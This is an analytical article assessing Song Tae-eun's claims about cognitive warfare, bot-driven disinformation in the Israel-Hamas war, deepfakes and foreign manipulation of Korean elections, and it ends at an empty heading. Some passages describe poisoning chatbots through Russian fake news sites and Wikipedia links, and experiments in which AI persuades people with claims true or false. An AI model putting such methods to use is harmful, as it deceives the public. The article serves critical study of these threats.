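# Song Tae-eun on AI-generated disinformation, deepfakes and threats to democracy

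## Who is Song Tae-eun, and what does Song mean by cognitive warfare?

Song Tae-eun (송태은) is a South Korean scholar of international relations who studies how states and armed groups use false information and online manipulation against their enemies. Much of this work concerns cognitive warfare (인지전), by which Song means attacks on how an enemy's public and leaders perceive and think, meant to disrupt their decisions. Song believes that social media and artificial intelligence have made such attacks possible at any time, and that in peacetime the attackers aim to damage democratic institutions.

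Song teaches at the Korea National Diplomatic Academy, which is part of South Korea's foreign ministry, and holds the rank of assistant professor in its department for international security and Korean unification. According to *Tae-Eun Song*, a profile from the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy (CSDS) in Brussels, Song also sits on the advisory committee of the Cyber Operations Command, the South Korean military's cyber unit. Song is research director of the cybersecurity committees at the Korean Association of International Studies and the Korean Association of Cybersecurity Studies. Song has a master's degree from the University of California, San Diego, a doctorate from Seoul National University, and commendations from the South Korean army. The research interests listed in the profile include strategic communication, which is coordinated government messaging that serves a policy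 or security aim.

These posts probably influence Song's work. Someone who advises a military cyber unit and teaches at a foreign ministry's academy will tend to see disinformation as something foreign states do to Korea, and to ask which agency should detect and respond to it. An election lawyer or a media scholar might well start elsewhere, for example with domestic politicians or the danger of letting officials decide what is true.

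Others share Song's security view. In *한국의 디지털 민주주의 수호를 위한 제언*, a paper from the Asan Institute in Seoul on defending Korea's digital democracy, Shin (신, 2024) dates this view to 2016, when Russian online operations around the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election persuaded democracies that opinion manipulation from abroad was a real threat to national security. Shin adds that governments that must respect free expression cannot easily respond to rivals that don't observe that limit. Korea has its own reason to be careful, because a scandal that broke in 2013 revealed that staff of the National Intelligence Service and of the military's Cyber Command, the forerunner of the unit Song now advises, had covertly posted political comments aimed at South Koreans.

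### From psychological to cognitive warfare

Song has used different terms for the subject over the years. Song called it "cyber psychological warfare" in a 2021 article on hybrid threats (hostile acts that mix military and non-military means), and "information and psychological warfare" in a 2022 article on the war in Ukraine for the journal of the Korean Association of International Studies. The catalogue of the National Assembly Library in Seoul gives the 2022 article's subtitle in English as a competition of "narratives, digital platforms, and convening power", where convening power means the ability to gather supporters. The article's 76 references draw mainly on American military manuals, NATO research and Western news reports, and include a few Russia Today pages for Moscow's version of events.

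In 2023, IFANS, the academy's research institute, published the next work, *허위조작정보를 이용한 사이버 영향공작과 국가안보*, a policy study on cyber influence operations that use disinformation and how they affect national security. Its subtitle refers to both the state of the problem and countermeasures. Cognitive warfare first appeared in one of Song's titles in 2024, in an IFANS paper (number 2024-11) on the war between Israel and Hamas.

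In September of that year, Song (2024) set out the idea in general terms in *현대 전쟁의 사이버 인지전과 뇌과학의 무기화* (roughly, "cyber cognitive warfare in modern war and the weaponisation of brain science"). The essay appeared in the magazine of the Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRi), a Korean public research body. The definitions and arguments below come from it, except where Song's lecture or book is named. The essay is six pages long, and its reference list has three entries, all of them Song's own papers from 2022, 2023 and 2024. Song names outside sources in the text for some of the figures, but gives readers little they could use to check the more general claims.

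Song has also written an IFANS paper on recent cyber threats and Korea's cyber diplomacy in the Indo-Pacific. It appeared in February 2025 on Korea University's *기타자료*, an online list of policy papers. In April 2025 Song lectured to students at Chung-Ang University in Seoul. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation (FNF), a German liberal foundation that co-hosted the lecture series, published an account of the talk, *Cyber and Cognitive Warfare in the Digital Age* (2025).

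Song then published a 296-page book for general readers in June, which the Brussels profile calls *Cognitive Warfare: Psychological Tactics of Brain-Hacking*. The chapter list on the bookseller's page, Librairie Coréenne's *Cognitive warfare, psychological warfare tactics that hack the brain*, begins with anger, fear and dopamine and covers disinformation only in the fourth of five chapters. One section there is about why democracies are vulnerable to hybrid warfare. The publisher's blurb on the same page, which describes a single meme changing the course of a war, is much more sensational than Song's essay, and it would be unfair to hold Song to it.

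### What counts as cognitive warfare

Song defines cognitive warfare as a form of war that attacks the process by which an enemy thinks. The targets are individuals, the wider public and the military command, and the attacker wants them to make decisions that suit the attacker. Song describes three effects:

- **Division.** The attacker drives a wedge between the enemy and its allies or friends, or leads them to pursue different interests.
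- **Distraction.** The attacker raises threats and issues, real or imaginary, so that the enemy cannot concentrate on its own objective.
- **Information overload.** The attacker sends out so much information that the enemy cannot pick out what matters.

All three serve one end, which is to disrupt and destroy the enemy's decision-making.

This definition doesn't require lying. In Song's account, for example, Ukraine has done better than Russia at cognitive warfare because Western help gave it true information and control of the channels, with little role for AI. Western governments supplied sensitive intelligence about Russian forces ahead of events, which made Ukraine's story more persuasive. Western companies also run nearly all the large platforms, and Meta and Google closed the pages of the Russian state outlets RT, Sputnik and TASS and blocked updates to their apps.

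Song nonetheless focuses mostly on deception, for which Korean has two distinct terms. Disinformation (허위조작정보) is false or manipulated information that someone spreads in order to deceive, while misinformation (허위정보) is false information whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Song writes that in the Ukraine and Gaza wars, both come from people and from generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Both spread over social media, often with the help of bot accounts, which use software to post or share automatically.

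The essay does not mention deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that show people saying or doing things they did not. The foundation's account of the April 2025 lecture includes them in a list of threats that runs from phishing to AI-generated propaganda. This is weak evidence that Song has a developed view of deepfakes.

The concept also includes some ordinary hacking. Song treats information operations as central, meaning an army's efforts to gather information about its enemy and know more than the enemy does. This requires access to the networks that carry the information, so those networks become targets. Song's example is Russia's malware attack on the American satellite company Viasat, an hour before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Ukrainian forces were using Viasat to command their troops. Commanders who have lost their communications cannot judge a battlefield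 or direct a response, even if, as in this attack, nobody has been deceived.

Song defines cognitive warfare by its effect on decisions, but the figures in the essay, mostly about bots and posts in the Israel-Hamas war, measure how much material went out and how many people it reached. This is a weakness because the figures don't show whether the material changed any commander's or government's decisions, which is much harder to establish.

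### Why the older term gave way

Song concedes that psychological warfare and cognitive warfare are practically the same concept. Psychological operations aim to break an enemy's morale and will to resist while strengthening the resolve of one's own side and allies. Song says that cognitive warfare uses similar tactics, as did the propaganda contest of the Cold War. Song offers two reasons for the new name, but is cautious about whether they fully explain it.

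Song's argument starts with the internet and social media, which let a message cross borders instantly and reach a far larger audience than before. A dispute between two countries can now stir opinion around the world as well as at home. This makes it easier for a government to win over world opinion, or to influence a rival state's public so that the state adopts a foreign or military policy the government prefers. Song concludes that one country can now run influence operations against another at any time.

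The other reason is that AI algorithms make it easy to produce information and build narratives for a particular audience, and to deliver them quickly and in bulk. That audience may be political leaders, military commanders or the general public.

These are good reasons to think the activity has grown, but weaker reasons to rename it, since psychological warfare with faster and cheaper tools is still psychological warfare. The idea of beating an enemy's mind is not new either. Carloto (2025), in *Cognitive warfare*, traces it to Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist, who held that victory means destroying an enemy's psychic as well as physical forces.

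Brain science provides a better reason, and Song comes close to giving it. In an extract from the book on Librairie Coréenne's page, Song lists brain science, communications technology and AI as causes of the rise of cognitive warfare. Song writes in the prologue that the brain has become easier to fool, though people have not become more foolish.

Song also discusses attacks that use brainwaves. Researchers can now observe which parts of the brain become active, and how brainwaves change, when a person is angry, sad or in love. Song reasons that AI could analyse the brainwaves that go with a given thought or action, and that an attacker could use the results to direct brainwaves at a person or group, change their emotions and trigger a particular behaviour. If that worked, it would be an attack on cognition that needed no message, and the old term would not cover it. But Song gives no example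 of anyone doing it, and treats such attacks as already real in one sentence but says in a later one that they may become possible.

Song also stretches the term to cover attacks on military AI. As commanders come to rely on AI for advice, or let it decide for them, an attacker can corrupt decisions by corrupting the data that trains the AI. This fits reasonably well with a definition based on decisions. It is harder to see why Song also counts making a soldier's exoskeleton or night-vision equipment malfunction. On that reading, almost anything that makes an army fight worse would qualify, and the word "cognitive" would exclude very little.

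### War and peace

Song calls cognitive warfare in peacetime an influence operation (영향공작), meaning an organised, often covert attempt to shift opinion in another country. The purpose is to unsettle that country's public opinion and improve the diplomatic or military position of the state behind it. Song notes that these operations are also called disinformation campaigns, because states often spread disinformation on a large scale during them.

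Song argues that these operations aim to damage democratic institutions, as well as to distort opinion and stir up social conflict. The public could first lose trust in its government, subversive movements could then arise from below, and the state could eventually weaken or even cease to function. Song gives no example of a country that has gone through this sequence. Western countries see such operations as a challenge to their sovereignty because of this risk, and Song presents them as a matter for the armed forces and the intelligence services together.

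Song also writes that state-backed disinformation is in effect "cyber terror" or a "cyberattack", because states use algorithms to spread it in an organised, rapid and concentrated way. This classification is important, but Song spends only one sentence on it. A cyberattack usually breaks into a computer system or disables it. A disinformation campaign mostly uses social media as its owners intended, and the people who pass the material on are often citizens who believe it. Calling the whole campaign an attack makes a military response look natural, but those citizens have a right to speak, and the essay does not discuss freedom of expression.

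The line between war and peace is also unclear. Ushiwaka (牛若, 2026), in *認知戦における「修正ナラティブ」と政府信頼性*, a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, says that the cognitive war over Ukraine began before the invasion. Russia spread justifications for months, and shortly before its troops crossed the border, a cyberattack left a message on Ukrainian government websites telling readers to fear the worst. Ushiwaka quotes Japan's 2022 national security strategy, which describes information warfare as constant and as blurring the distinction between peacetime and emergency. In a lecture, according to FNF's account, Song similarly used Ukraine to show cyber operations as a prelude to conventional attack, citing a wave of them on more than 300 Ukrainian systems the day before the invasion.

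By Song's definitions, the same Russian message would be part of an influence operation in January 2022 but part of cognitive warfare in March. The techniques can be the same, but the legal situation is different. Because that situation determines which powers a government can properly use in response, the distinction matters most in the cases where it is hardest to draw.

### NATO and an unsettled concept

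Song treats NATO as the model for how a state should take cognitive warfare seriously. According to the essay, Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, which Song credits largely to psychological warfare, alarmed the alliance into studying the problem before anyone else did. Research in 2016 and 2017 led to the view that the human mind would become a sixth domain of operations, after land, sea, air, cyberspace and space. From 2021, Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that plans for future wars, developed the idea within its Warfighting Capstone Concept. Song expected NATO's Military Committee to give the concept final approval in 2024. Those working on it included brain scientists, psychologists, computer scientists, humanities scholars and fighter pilots, and this range of expertise seems to have impressed Song.

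Another Korean study, Park's (2024) *A Study on North Korea's Cognitive Warfare against South Korea*, also defines cognitive warfare as a way of distorting an enemy's decisions, but starts from Russian and Chinese doctrine. Park draws on Russia's "reflexive control", in which one side feeds the other information that leads it to choose what the first side wants, and China's "three warfares" of public opinion, psychology and law, then applies both to North Korea. Song's essay discusses what Korea should do but includes no Korean case, although one was available. Shin records that South Korea's National Cyber Security Center had reported in November 2023 on Chinese influence activity through websites posing as news outlets.

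Western governments and scholars have not agreed on what the term covers. *A Systematic Review Of Cognitive And Psychological Warfare* found the concept still blurred in both academic writing and Western military doctrine. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 orders the Department of War to define cognitive warfare and distinguish it from existing information activities. *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026), an article written in response for *Small Wars Journal*, proposes a definition that centres on decisions, as Song's does, but distinguishes cognitive warfare from psychological operations and influence activities on seven dimensions. Song treats cognitive warfare as nearly identical to psychological operations and as another name for influence activities, so an official American definition like the article's would be hard to reconcile with Song's.

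## How does Song think AI changes disinformation?

Song thinks AI mainly lets attackers put out more false material, spread it faster, and tailor it more closely to an audience. The main example is the Israel-Hamas war in October 2023, when Song says automated accounts favouring Hamas overwhelmed those favouring Israel. The example is weaker than it looks because Song reports several of the figures inaccurately and very little of the evidence concerns propagandists using AI.

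### From a false post to a shift in opinion

In Song's account, the process starts when people and generative AI produce false content. Song gives no example of AI-made material from Gaza or Ukraine, but Asia Business Daily's *SNS: The New Frontline in the Israel-Hamas War* reproduces an AI-generated picture that spread on X, supposedly of a child killed by Israeli bombing. Propagandists also used simpler methods that require only basic editing software. The Jerusalem Post's *1 in 4 social media accounts discussing Hamas right now* reports a description by a manager at the Israeli security firm Cyabra of hostage videos from which propagandists had kept only the moments without violence.

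Bot accounts then post the material quickly and in bulk. They also add the other side's hashtags. In Song's example, pro-Hamas accounts attached #IStandWithIsrael and #Israel to their posts so that people looking for pro-Israel material would see them.

Finally, the volume changes what the public sees. Song doesn't explain this step in any detail. The internet scholar Adrienne Massanari explained it more fully to the news site Semafor, using TikTok as an example. She said posts build on one another until everything on the platform seems to come from one perspective, which draws in more people to post. However, according to the BBC's *Slick videos or more 'authentic' content?*, TikTok's algorithm recommends videos similar to those a user has watched to the end, so even a large number of posts may not spread widely if nobody finishes watching them.

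Bots can bury a subject as well as promote one, and burying it doesn't require the attacker to persuade anyone. Song's book has a section on "sexbots that hide protests", which cover up political stories, according to the publisher's description on Librairie Coréenne's page. This tactic resembles the information overload in Song's definition of cognitive warfare.

Song also describes a profit motive for spreading disinformation. During the Israel-Hamas war, many accounts that X classed as trustworthy put "OSINT" in their names or posts and spread false war news indiscriminately. The term, short for open-source intelligence, suggests expertise in analysing public material such as satellite pictures and videos. X had recently begun selling verification badges and sharing advertising revenue with popular accounts, which gave their owners a reason to seek attention. Song says people could no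 longer tell whether such accounts wanted money or political influence, and trust in war news on social media fell badly.

This observation is a problem for the rest of Song's account, because the same behaviour, such as using both sides' hashtags, can have either motive. Radway and Edelson, in *Updating our Israel/Gaza analysis 2 Years On*, collected TikTok videos from early September 2025 and found almost none with both sides' hashtags. They left the few they found out of the analysis because these looked like attempts to farm views. Cyabra interpreted the same behaviour in 2023 as a propaganda tactic. Either interpretation could be right for a given account, and counting hashtags can't show which one is.

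### The figures from October 2023

Song says Israel had the early advantage. Its government paid platforms to carry advertisements about Israeli casualties, mostly aimed at Europe. *Israel floods social media to shape opinion around the war* (Martin, Goujard and Fuchs, 2023) described dozens of these advertisements, with brutal and emotional images, on X, YouTube and other platforms. Messages supporting Hamas then overtook Israel's in speed and quantity.

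Most of Song's numbers for this reversal come from Cyabra's *1 in 4 Profiles Are Pro-Hamas Fake Accounts*, which covers the first two days of the war, and The Economist's *Survey: Israel is more popular than social-media posts suggest* (2023). For the Economist article, the firm DMR classified a million posts from Instagram, X and YouTube. Song names no source for the TikTok figures, but the same numbers appear in Axios' *On TikTok, views of pro-Palestine posts far surpass views of pro-Israel posts* (2023).

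| Song's essay | The original figure |
|---|---|
| Four times as many pro-Palestinian as pro-Israeli posts from 7 to 23 October | The Economist: 3.9 times as many by 19 October, after rough equality on 7 October |
| One in four accounts supporting Hamas was a bot | Cyabra: one in four of all 162,000 profiles it scanned in the conversation was fake |
| 312,000 pro-Hamas posts in two days, or one every few minutes | Cyabra: the same total, but "every few minutes" describes single accounts |
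| 530 million viewers in two days | Cyabra: 531 million views |
| Four times as many followers for #StandwithPalestine as for #StandwithIsrael, 23 to 30 October | Axios: nearly four times as many views, over two weeks |
| 210,000 posts by Palestinian accounts against 17,000 by pro-Israel accounts, 23 to 30 October | Axios: the same numbers of TikTok posts with each hashtag since 16 October, by anyone |

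Some of these mistakes are small, and one probably understates Song's case. If all the fake profiles supported Hamas and some of the real ones did not, more than a quarter of the pro-Hamas accounts were fake.

Song's rate of "one every few minutes" fits the busiest account Song mentions, under the name Muhammad Taha, which posted 616 times in two days, or once every 4.7 minutes around the clock. The rate is too low by a factor of several hundred for the total of 312,000 posts, which works out at about 108 a minute.

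But the total averages fewer than eight posts in two days for each of Cyabra's 40,695 fake profiles, which an enthusiastic person can easily manage. The Taha account posted about 80 times as often as the average, so it is a poor guide to the others. Cyabra must have judged most of them fake on other grounds. It told The Jerusalem Post that it considers between 600 and 800 features of an account's behaviour, such as the hours at which it posts and how its owner created it, but its write-up gives no error rate. A fake profile also isn't necessarily a bot, since a person can run one by hand. Song's own book allows for this, as an extract on Librairie Coréenne's page says that internet trolls may be real people or bots controlled by AI algorithms.

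The 312,000 posts that Cyabra counted were pro-Hamas posts from profiles it considered fake. Its manager said the company does not check facts, so some of the posts may have been opinion or even true. One theme in them was that Hamas had attacked in response to Israeli forces entering the Al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem. Israeli forces had entered the mosque that April and detained 350 people, although some of the posts passed off old footage as new.

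It is also unclear how far the fake accounts dominated the conversation. Cyabra analysed 2 million posts, pictures and videos. If that total included the fake accounts' 312,000 posts, they made up about 16 per cent of it. Those posts drew 371,000 replies and shares, or just over one each, and some of these may have come from other fake accounts.

Song calls these accounts "AI bots", but Cyabra did not report that AI ran them or wrote their posts. The known uses of AI in this case were in the analysis, where Cyabra used machine learning to identify fake profiles and DMR used it to sort posts by the side they supported. The people behind the fake accounts may also have used AI, but Song's figures are not evidence that they did.

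### Do bots lead cognitive warfare?

Song concludes that it is no exaggeration to say bots lead cognitive warfare on today's social media. This directly follows a comparison of 210,000 TikTok posts under one hashtag with 17,000 under another. Anyone could use either hashtag, so the counts are not evidence about bots.

Geography explains a good deal of the gap. Axios reports that #StandwithPalestine was most popular in Malaysia, then Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Qatar. In the United States its lead was much smaller, at 8,000 to 3,000. Semafor found that TikTok users in Iraq, a country of 44 million people, had watched videos tagged with the Arabic word for Palestine 3 billion times in about a month. TikTok said that American views favoured Israel, with 46 million for #standwithisrael against 29 million for #standwithpalestine between 7 and 31 October, according to Ynetnews'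 *TikTok denies pushing pro-Palestine content*. TikTok was defending itself against accusations of bias, so it had reason to choose a flattering comparison, but the figures still show how much the answer depends on the country and the dates.

The larger number of pro-Palestinian posts also drew less attention than Song implies. They outnumbered pro-Israeli posts by about 12 to 1 worldwide but got only about four times the views, so the average post with the pro-Israel hashtag got roughly three times as many views as the average pro-Palestinian post.

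The gap has also lasted. Radway and Edelson found about 17 pro-Palestinian TikTok posts for every pro-Israeli one in September 2025, compared with 20 in their first analysis. They cite April 2025 polling in which 71 per cent of Democrats under 50 and 50 per cent of Republicans under 50 had a negative view of Israel. The simpler explanation is that young people, who are TikTok's main users, were posting what they thought, although a bot campaign could in principle run for two years.

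Real users can also produce the patterns that people associate with bots. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, investigates online manipulation. Its *Online tool helps social media accounts amplify pro-Israel messages* (2024) reports that in the first days of the war, thousands of accounts on X posted identical pro-Israel replies copied from a website called Words of Iron. DFRLab's *Network of South Asian Twitter accounts spreading Israel-Palestine war disinformation* (2023) identified at least 25 accounts, many claiming to be in India, that seemed to be coordinating copied messages aimed at both sides. Neither finding fits a simple contest between Hamas's bots and Israel's official messaging.

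Song is at first more careful about who was responsible, writing that Hamas's advantage "may" have come from more aggressive use of bots or from a joint effort by sympathetic countries such as Iran. In the next sentence, however, Song treats the fake accounts' lead as proof that Hamas had prepared its online campaign thoroughly before the war. The best support for this is Cyabra's finding that some of the profiles were more than a year old and had been inactive until the fighting began. That suggests someone planned ahead, although people also buy and sell old accounts. Cyabra's manager thought the coordination looked more like the work of a state than of a terrorist group.

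There is some indirect evidence of outside help. The German Marshall Fund's *An Autocratic Opening* found that engagement with Iranian state-backed posts surged in October 2023. Iran posted them openly through its own channels, so the surge shows that it gained an audience, not that it was running bots for Hamas. *#WeAreNotSafe*, from the Israeli counter-terrorism institute ICT, describes a coordinated network of thousands of accounts directed at Israelis. Some accounts had Jordanian and Egyptian phone numbers, and the tactics resembled earlier Iranian campaigns, but the investigators could not trace the network's exact origin.

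Even if bots had produced most of the posts, Song would still need to show that the posts changed minds. Song attributes much of the harsh international criticism of Israel to Hamas's cognitive warfare, alongside the civilian deaths from Israeli air strikes on refugee camps in Gaza. The essay doesn't separate the two causes, and the deaths alone could explain most of the criticism.

Song takes the four-to-one ratio from an article in The Economist but leaves out the article's argument that posts don't reliably reflect public opinion. On 20 October, pro-Palestinian posts on American social media were twice as common as pro-Israeli ones, but a YouGov poll found three Americans backing Israel for every one who backed the Palestinians. In Britain, pro-Palestinian posts outnumbered pro-Israeli ones by six to one on a day when a poll found equal support for each side. The article attributes the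 difference partly to social media users being young and partly to the sample excluding Facebook, whose users are older. This is the part of the article that bears most directly on whether the volume of posts persuades people, although polls taken two weeks into a war can't rule out a slower effect.

Others who study cognitive warfare put less weight on volume. Ushiwaka, of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, writes that the side with more information does not automatically win, because the outcome depends on which way of seeing events takes root in a society. People with no time to examine a message judge it partly by whether they trust the sender, so an unknown account with no followers is at a disadvantage unless thousands of other accounts appear to agree with it.

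### Why Ukraine is different

Song attributes Ukraine's advantage over Russia to Western intelligence and Western companies' control of the platforms. Song thinks Meta and Google blocked Russia's story effectively, but gives no figures for how much Russian material still got through.

The claim that bots lead cognitive warfare is hard to reconcile with Song's own account of Ukraine, where accurate information and control of the channels mattered more. Control of the channels doesn't explain Gaza well either. American companies also run X, Instagram and YouTube, where pro-Palestinian posts took the lead, and TikTok bans Hamas. Telegram is the exception, since terrorist content spread there mostly without interference, according to DFRLab's *Distortion by design* (2023).

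A more likely reason for the difference is that a company can close a few official outlets' pages much more easily than it can silence millions of users who sympathise with one side. If so, widespread public sympathy for the Palestinians mattered more than Hamas's bots.

### Deepfakes and AI-written propaganda

According to FNF's account, Song listed deepfakes among other threats in an April 2025 lecture, but gave no example and did not argue that they work better than other falsehoods. The book's table of contents includes a section on AI chatbots as a "dangerous assistant", but the heading alone does not show what Song thinks of propaganda written by chatbots.

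The war in Ukraine offered an obvious case that would have suited Song's theory better than the hashtag counts. On 16 March 2022, a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky announcing surrender spread around the world, and hackers got it onto a live Ukrainian television broadcast, according to Zhang and Xiao's Chinese study of deepfakes in international politics, *深度伪造与国际政治的新图像时代* (张锐, 肖毅, 2025). The case fits the theory because it combined a forged message, a hack and mass distribution in an attempt to weaken a country's will to fight. The attempt failed, with Zelensky quickly denying the surrender and Ukrainian forces fighting on.

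Zhang and Xiao think that technical difficulty, the social and cultural setting, and the precautions of likely targets still limit deepfakes. They also distinguish deceptive deepfakes from those made for publicity, entertainment or criticism, which can help an audience understand real events. Song lists deepfakes only as a threat.

### From messages to brains and training data

Song predicts that advances in brain science will eventually turn today's indirect attacks through social media into a more direct contest over the brain, with neuro-weapons and interfaces that let soldiers control weapons with their brainwaves. Song reasons that an attacker who could act on the enemy's brain directly would choose that over disinformation.

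This gives attackers a reason to attempt brainwave attacks but doesn't show that they can carry them out. Some paralysed patients can operate devices through brain signals, but Song gives no example of a brainwave attack. Attackers also might not prefer such a weapon if it existed, since a false story is cheap to produce, spreads across borders without their help and is easy to disown.

Song's other forecast, that enemies will corrupt the training data of the AI commanders rely on, is more plausible. Song connects this to neuroscience by saying that data from brain research will feed into algorithms modelled on the brain. But the forecast doesn't depend on that connection, because bad training data can produce bad advice whether or not the system resembles a brain.

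Something close to this has already happened to public chatbots. *俄羅斯利用AI打認知戰 西方國家強化媒體識讀教育* (Hong 洪, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the Pravda Network, a large group of fake news sites in many languages that Russian organisations set up and filled with propaganda. AI systems take in text from such sites through their training data and when they search for answers. The method works best on subjects that newspapers and television have not covered, because the system finds little else to use. In 2025 researchers found 1,907 links to the network's sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia, which chatbots rely on heavily.

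This supports Song's view that AI systems would themselves become targets. It also shows a way around the blocking of Russian state media, which Song considered highly effective. But the Wikipedia links measure how far the material has spread, not how often chatbots repeat it. A chatbot that answers the public is also a much easier target than a military system whose operators control its data, so Song's prediction about commanders' AI remains speculation.

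## Does the evidence show a threat to elections and democracy?

Foreign influence operations probably target South Korea, and recent experiments show that AI can be very persuasive in conversation. There is much less evidence that such operations have changed an election result or made people trust their government less.

Song argues that state-backed disinformation is in effect a cyberattack, which can destroy trust in government, set off revolt from below and weaken the state. Song reports that Western countries therefore regard it as a challenge to their sovereignty.

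AI-generated disinformation threatens elections and democracy only if such operations actually happen, AI makes them larger or more persuasive, and they change how people vote or whether they trust their institutions. The claim about sovereignty needs less evidence, because a foreign state that secretly interferes in another country's politics arguably violates its sovereignty even if it doesn't change a single vote. But it does need evidence that a foreign state was responsible.

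### Suspect accounts in Korean news comments

In *Cross-National Information Attacks*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched reader comments on Naver, South Korea's dominant news portal, for signs of foreign manipulation. They began with 70 accounts that the Institute for National Security Strategy, a South Korean research institute, had identified in 2024 as foreign actors promoting a foreign country's interests. They then collected all comments under the 262,875 articles on which those accounts had commented, along with comments by the accounts' followers and by users the accounts followed. This gave them 112 million comments, posted by about 4 million users between April 2006 and March 2025.

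Three of the researchers labelled about 1,500 comments by hand. The team used these to train a large language model, then used that model's output to train a smaller one that could process the whole collection efficiently. The smaller model estimates whether the writer seems to come from the foreign state, based on where they posted from and signs of non-native Korean. It also detects whether the writer morally condemns or praises a country, and which one. A comment counts as trolling if an apparently foreign writer condemns South Korea or the foreign state's rivals, or praises the foreign state or its partners.

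Another model then assessed each account using these results and the account's behaviour, such as how often it repeated itself and whether it followed any of the original 70. It flagged 23,998 accounts, about 0.6 per cent of the total. The researchers refer to the foreign state only as a "major neighboring state", but they mention its economic retaliation over the American THAAD missile defence system, which points to China.

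On average, 57 per cent of a flagged account's comments condemned South Korea and about 1 per cent praised the neighbouring state. Readers also responded better to condemnation, which matters because Naver ranks comments by their share of likes. Seven of the ten most common targets in the best-liked condemning comments were political leaders, including the liberals Moon Jae-in and Lee Jae-myung and the conservative Yoon Suk-yeol. This fits Song's claim that influence operations try to stir up social conflict.

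New suspect accounts also appeared more often around elections, at about 34 a week compared with 23 at other times. But elections attract ordinary commenters too, and their arrivals rose by 24 per cent. If new suspect accounts had risen at the same rate, there would have been about 28 a week, which leaves around six unexplained.

### Can the study identify a foreign state?

Kim and colleagues describe the accounts as algorithmic predictions, not independently verified state actors, and have given the list to Naver and the institute for checking. 김 (2026) reported the study under a less cautious headline, *2만여 개 네이버 계정, 韓 정치 갈등 조장* (roughly, "some 20,000 Naver accounts stir up Korean political conflict").

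The number is uncertain because the researchers trained and tested the account model on just 151 users, the 70 original accounts and 81 ordinary ones. They chose the ordinary users from 100 candidates, keeping only those whom all three reviewers cleared, which probably removed some of the difficult cases. The model scored 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. But if it wrongly flagged just one ordinary user in 200, it would produce about 20,000 false suspects among 4 million people, which is most of the total. A test on 81 ordinary users is much too small to rule out that error rate.

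The definition of trolling also covers a lot of normal political speech. Condemning South Korea includes condemning its leaders, and Koreans often condemn their own presidents. A comment is suspicious mainly because of evidence that its writer is foreign, but a Korean-speaking resident of China could give the same signals without working for anyone. The comment model gave even unflagged users an average score of 31 per cent for suspected foreign origin, which seems far too high for a Korean news site.

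The timing of the comments is better evidence. The daily activity of the flagged accounts had a correlation of 0.81 with that of the original 70, compared with 0.65 for ordinary users. The account model had not used daily timing to choose the flagged accounts, so the closer match suggests that some of them belong with the original 70. It doesn't show how many, or who controls them.

The study is not evidence that AI wrote the comments. Suspect activity peaked in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. The researchers think the original accounts may have used automation because they posted an average of 5,091 comments each, but over five years that would be fewer than three a day.

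### Counting deepfakes in Korean elections

AI-made election material has become more common in South Korea. In *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election*, Ahn (2026) cites the interior ministry as saying that officials detected 388 illegal items online, such as deepfake videos and images, during the 2024 general election and 10,510, about 27 times as many, during the 2025 presidential election.

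The ministry counted items that broke the law, whether or not they deceived voters. The total doesn't show how many people saw each item, and it depends partly on how hard officials looked. It also doesn't separate foreign from domestic material. A supporter who fakes a video of a rival candidate may well damage an election, but this is domestic campaigning, not the foreign attack Song describes.

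최 (2026) reported in December, in *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*, that police investigated 87 people over deepfakes and similar material in the June 2026 local elections and referred 26 of them to prosecutors. In the presidential election, they had investigated 26 people and referred 3. Deepfake suspects made up about 1 per cent of the 8,192 people investigated in the local elections. Police investigated 2,546 people for spreading falsehoods and other smears, so older methods of lying about a candidate remain far more common among the cases they pursue. The increase in deepfake cases is hard to interpret, because local elections have many more candidates than a presidential election and the police had sole responsibility for investigating election crime for the first time.

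The cybersecurity company Surfshark counted far fewer cases, finding 235 election deepfakes in news reports from 46 countries between January 2020 and September 2026. South Korea had 16, the most after the United States and India, according to 김 (2026), in *전 세계 선거 딥페이크 27% 증가…한국, 누적 사례 세계 3위*. The gap between 16 and 10,510 is mostly due to what each organisation counted, but it also suggests that very few of the items became news. In the first Korean case on Surfshark's list, a candidate campaigned with a deepfake avatar of themselves.

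### How persuasive is AI?

More material would matter less if it persuaded no one. The evidence on persuasion has changed a great deal since Song's 2024 essay.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and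 AI raised more than three times as much extra money as canvassers from a fundraising firm.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinion moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false.

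This gives Song some support, since it suggests that volume persuades people and that truth does little to protect them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) similarly found that AI models could substantially raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. However, a later correction reversed the increase, and telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

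But these experiments tested conversations, while Song writes mainly about masses of posts, such as those from the pro-Hamas accounts in 2023. The Oxford researcher Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that, in a study of more than 42,000 people, AI conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more effective than single written messages. The study also found that tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and background made little difference.

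The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders on opinions was no longer detectable, nor was the effect of AI or human persuaders on a new decision to donate.

### When nobody asks for an argument

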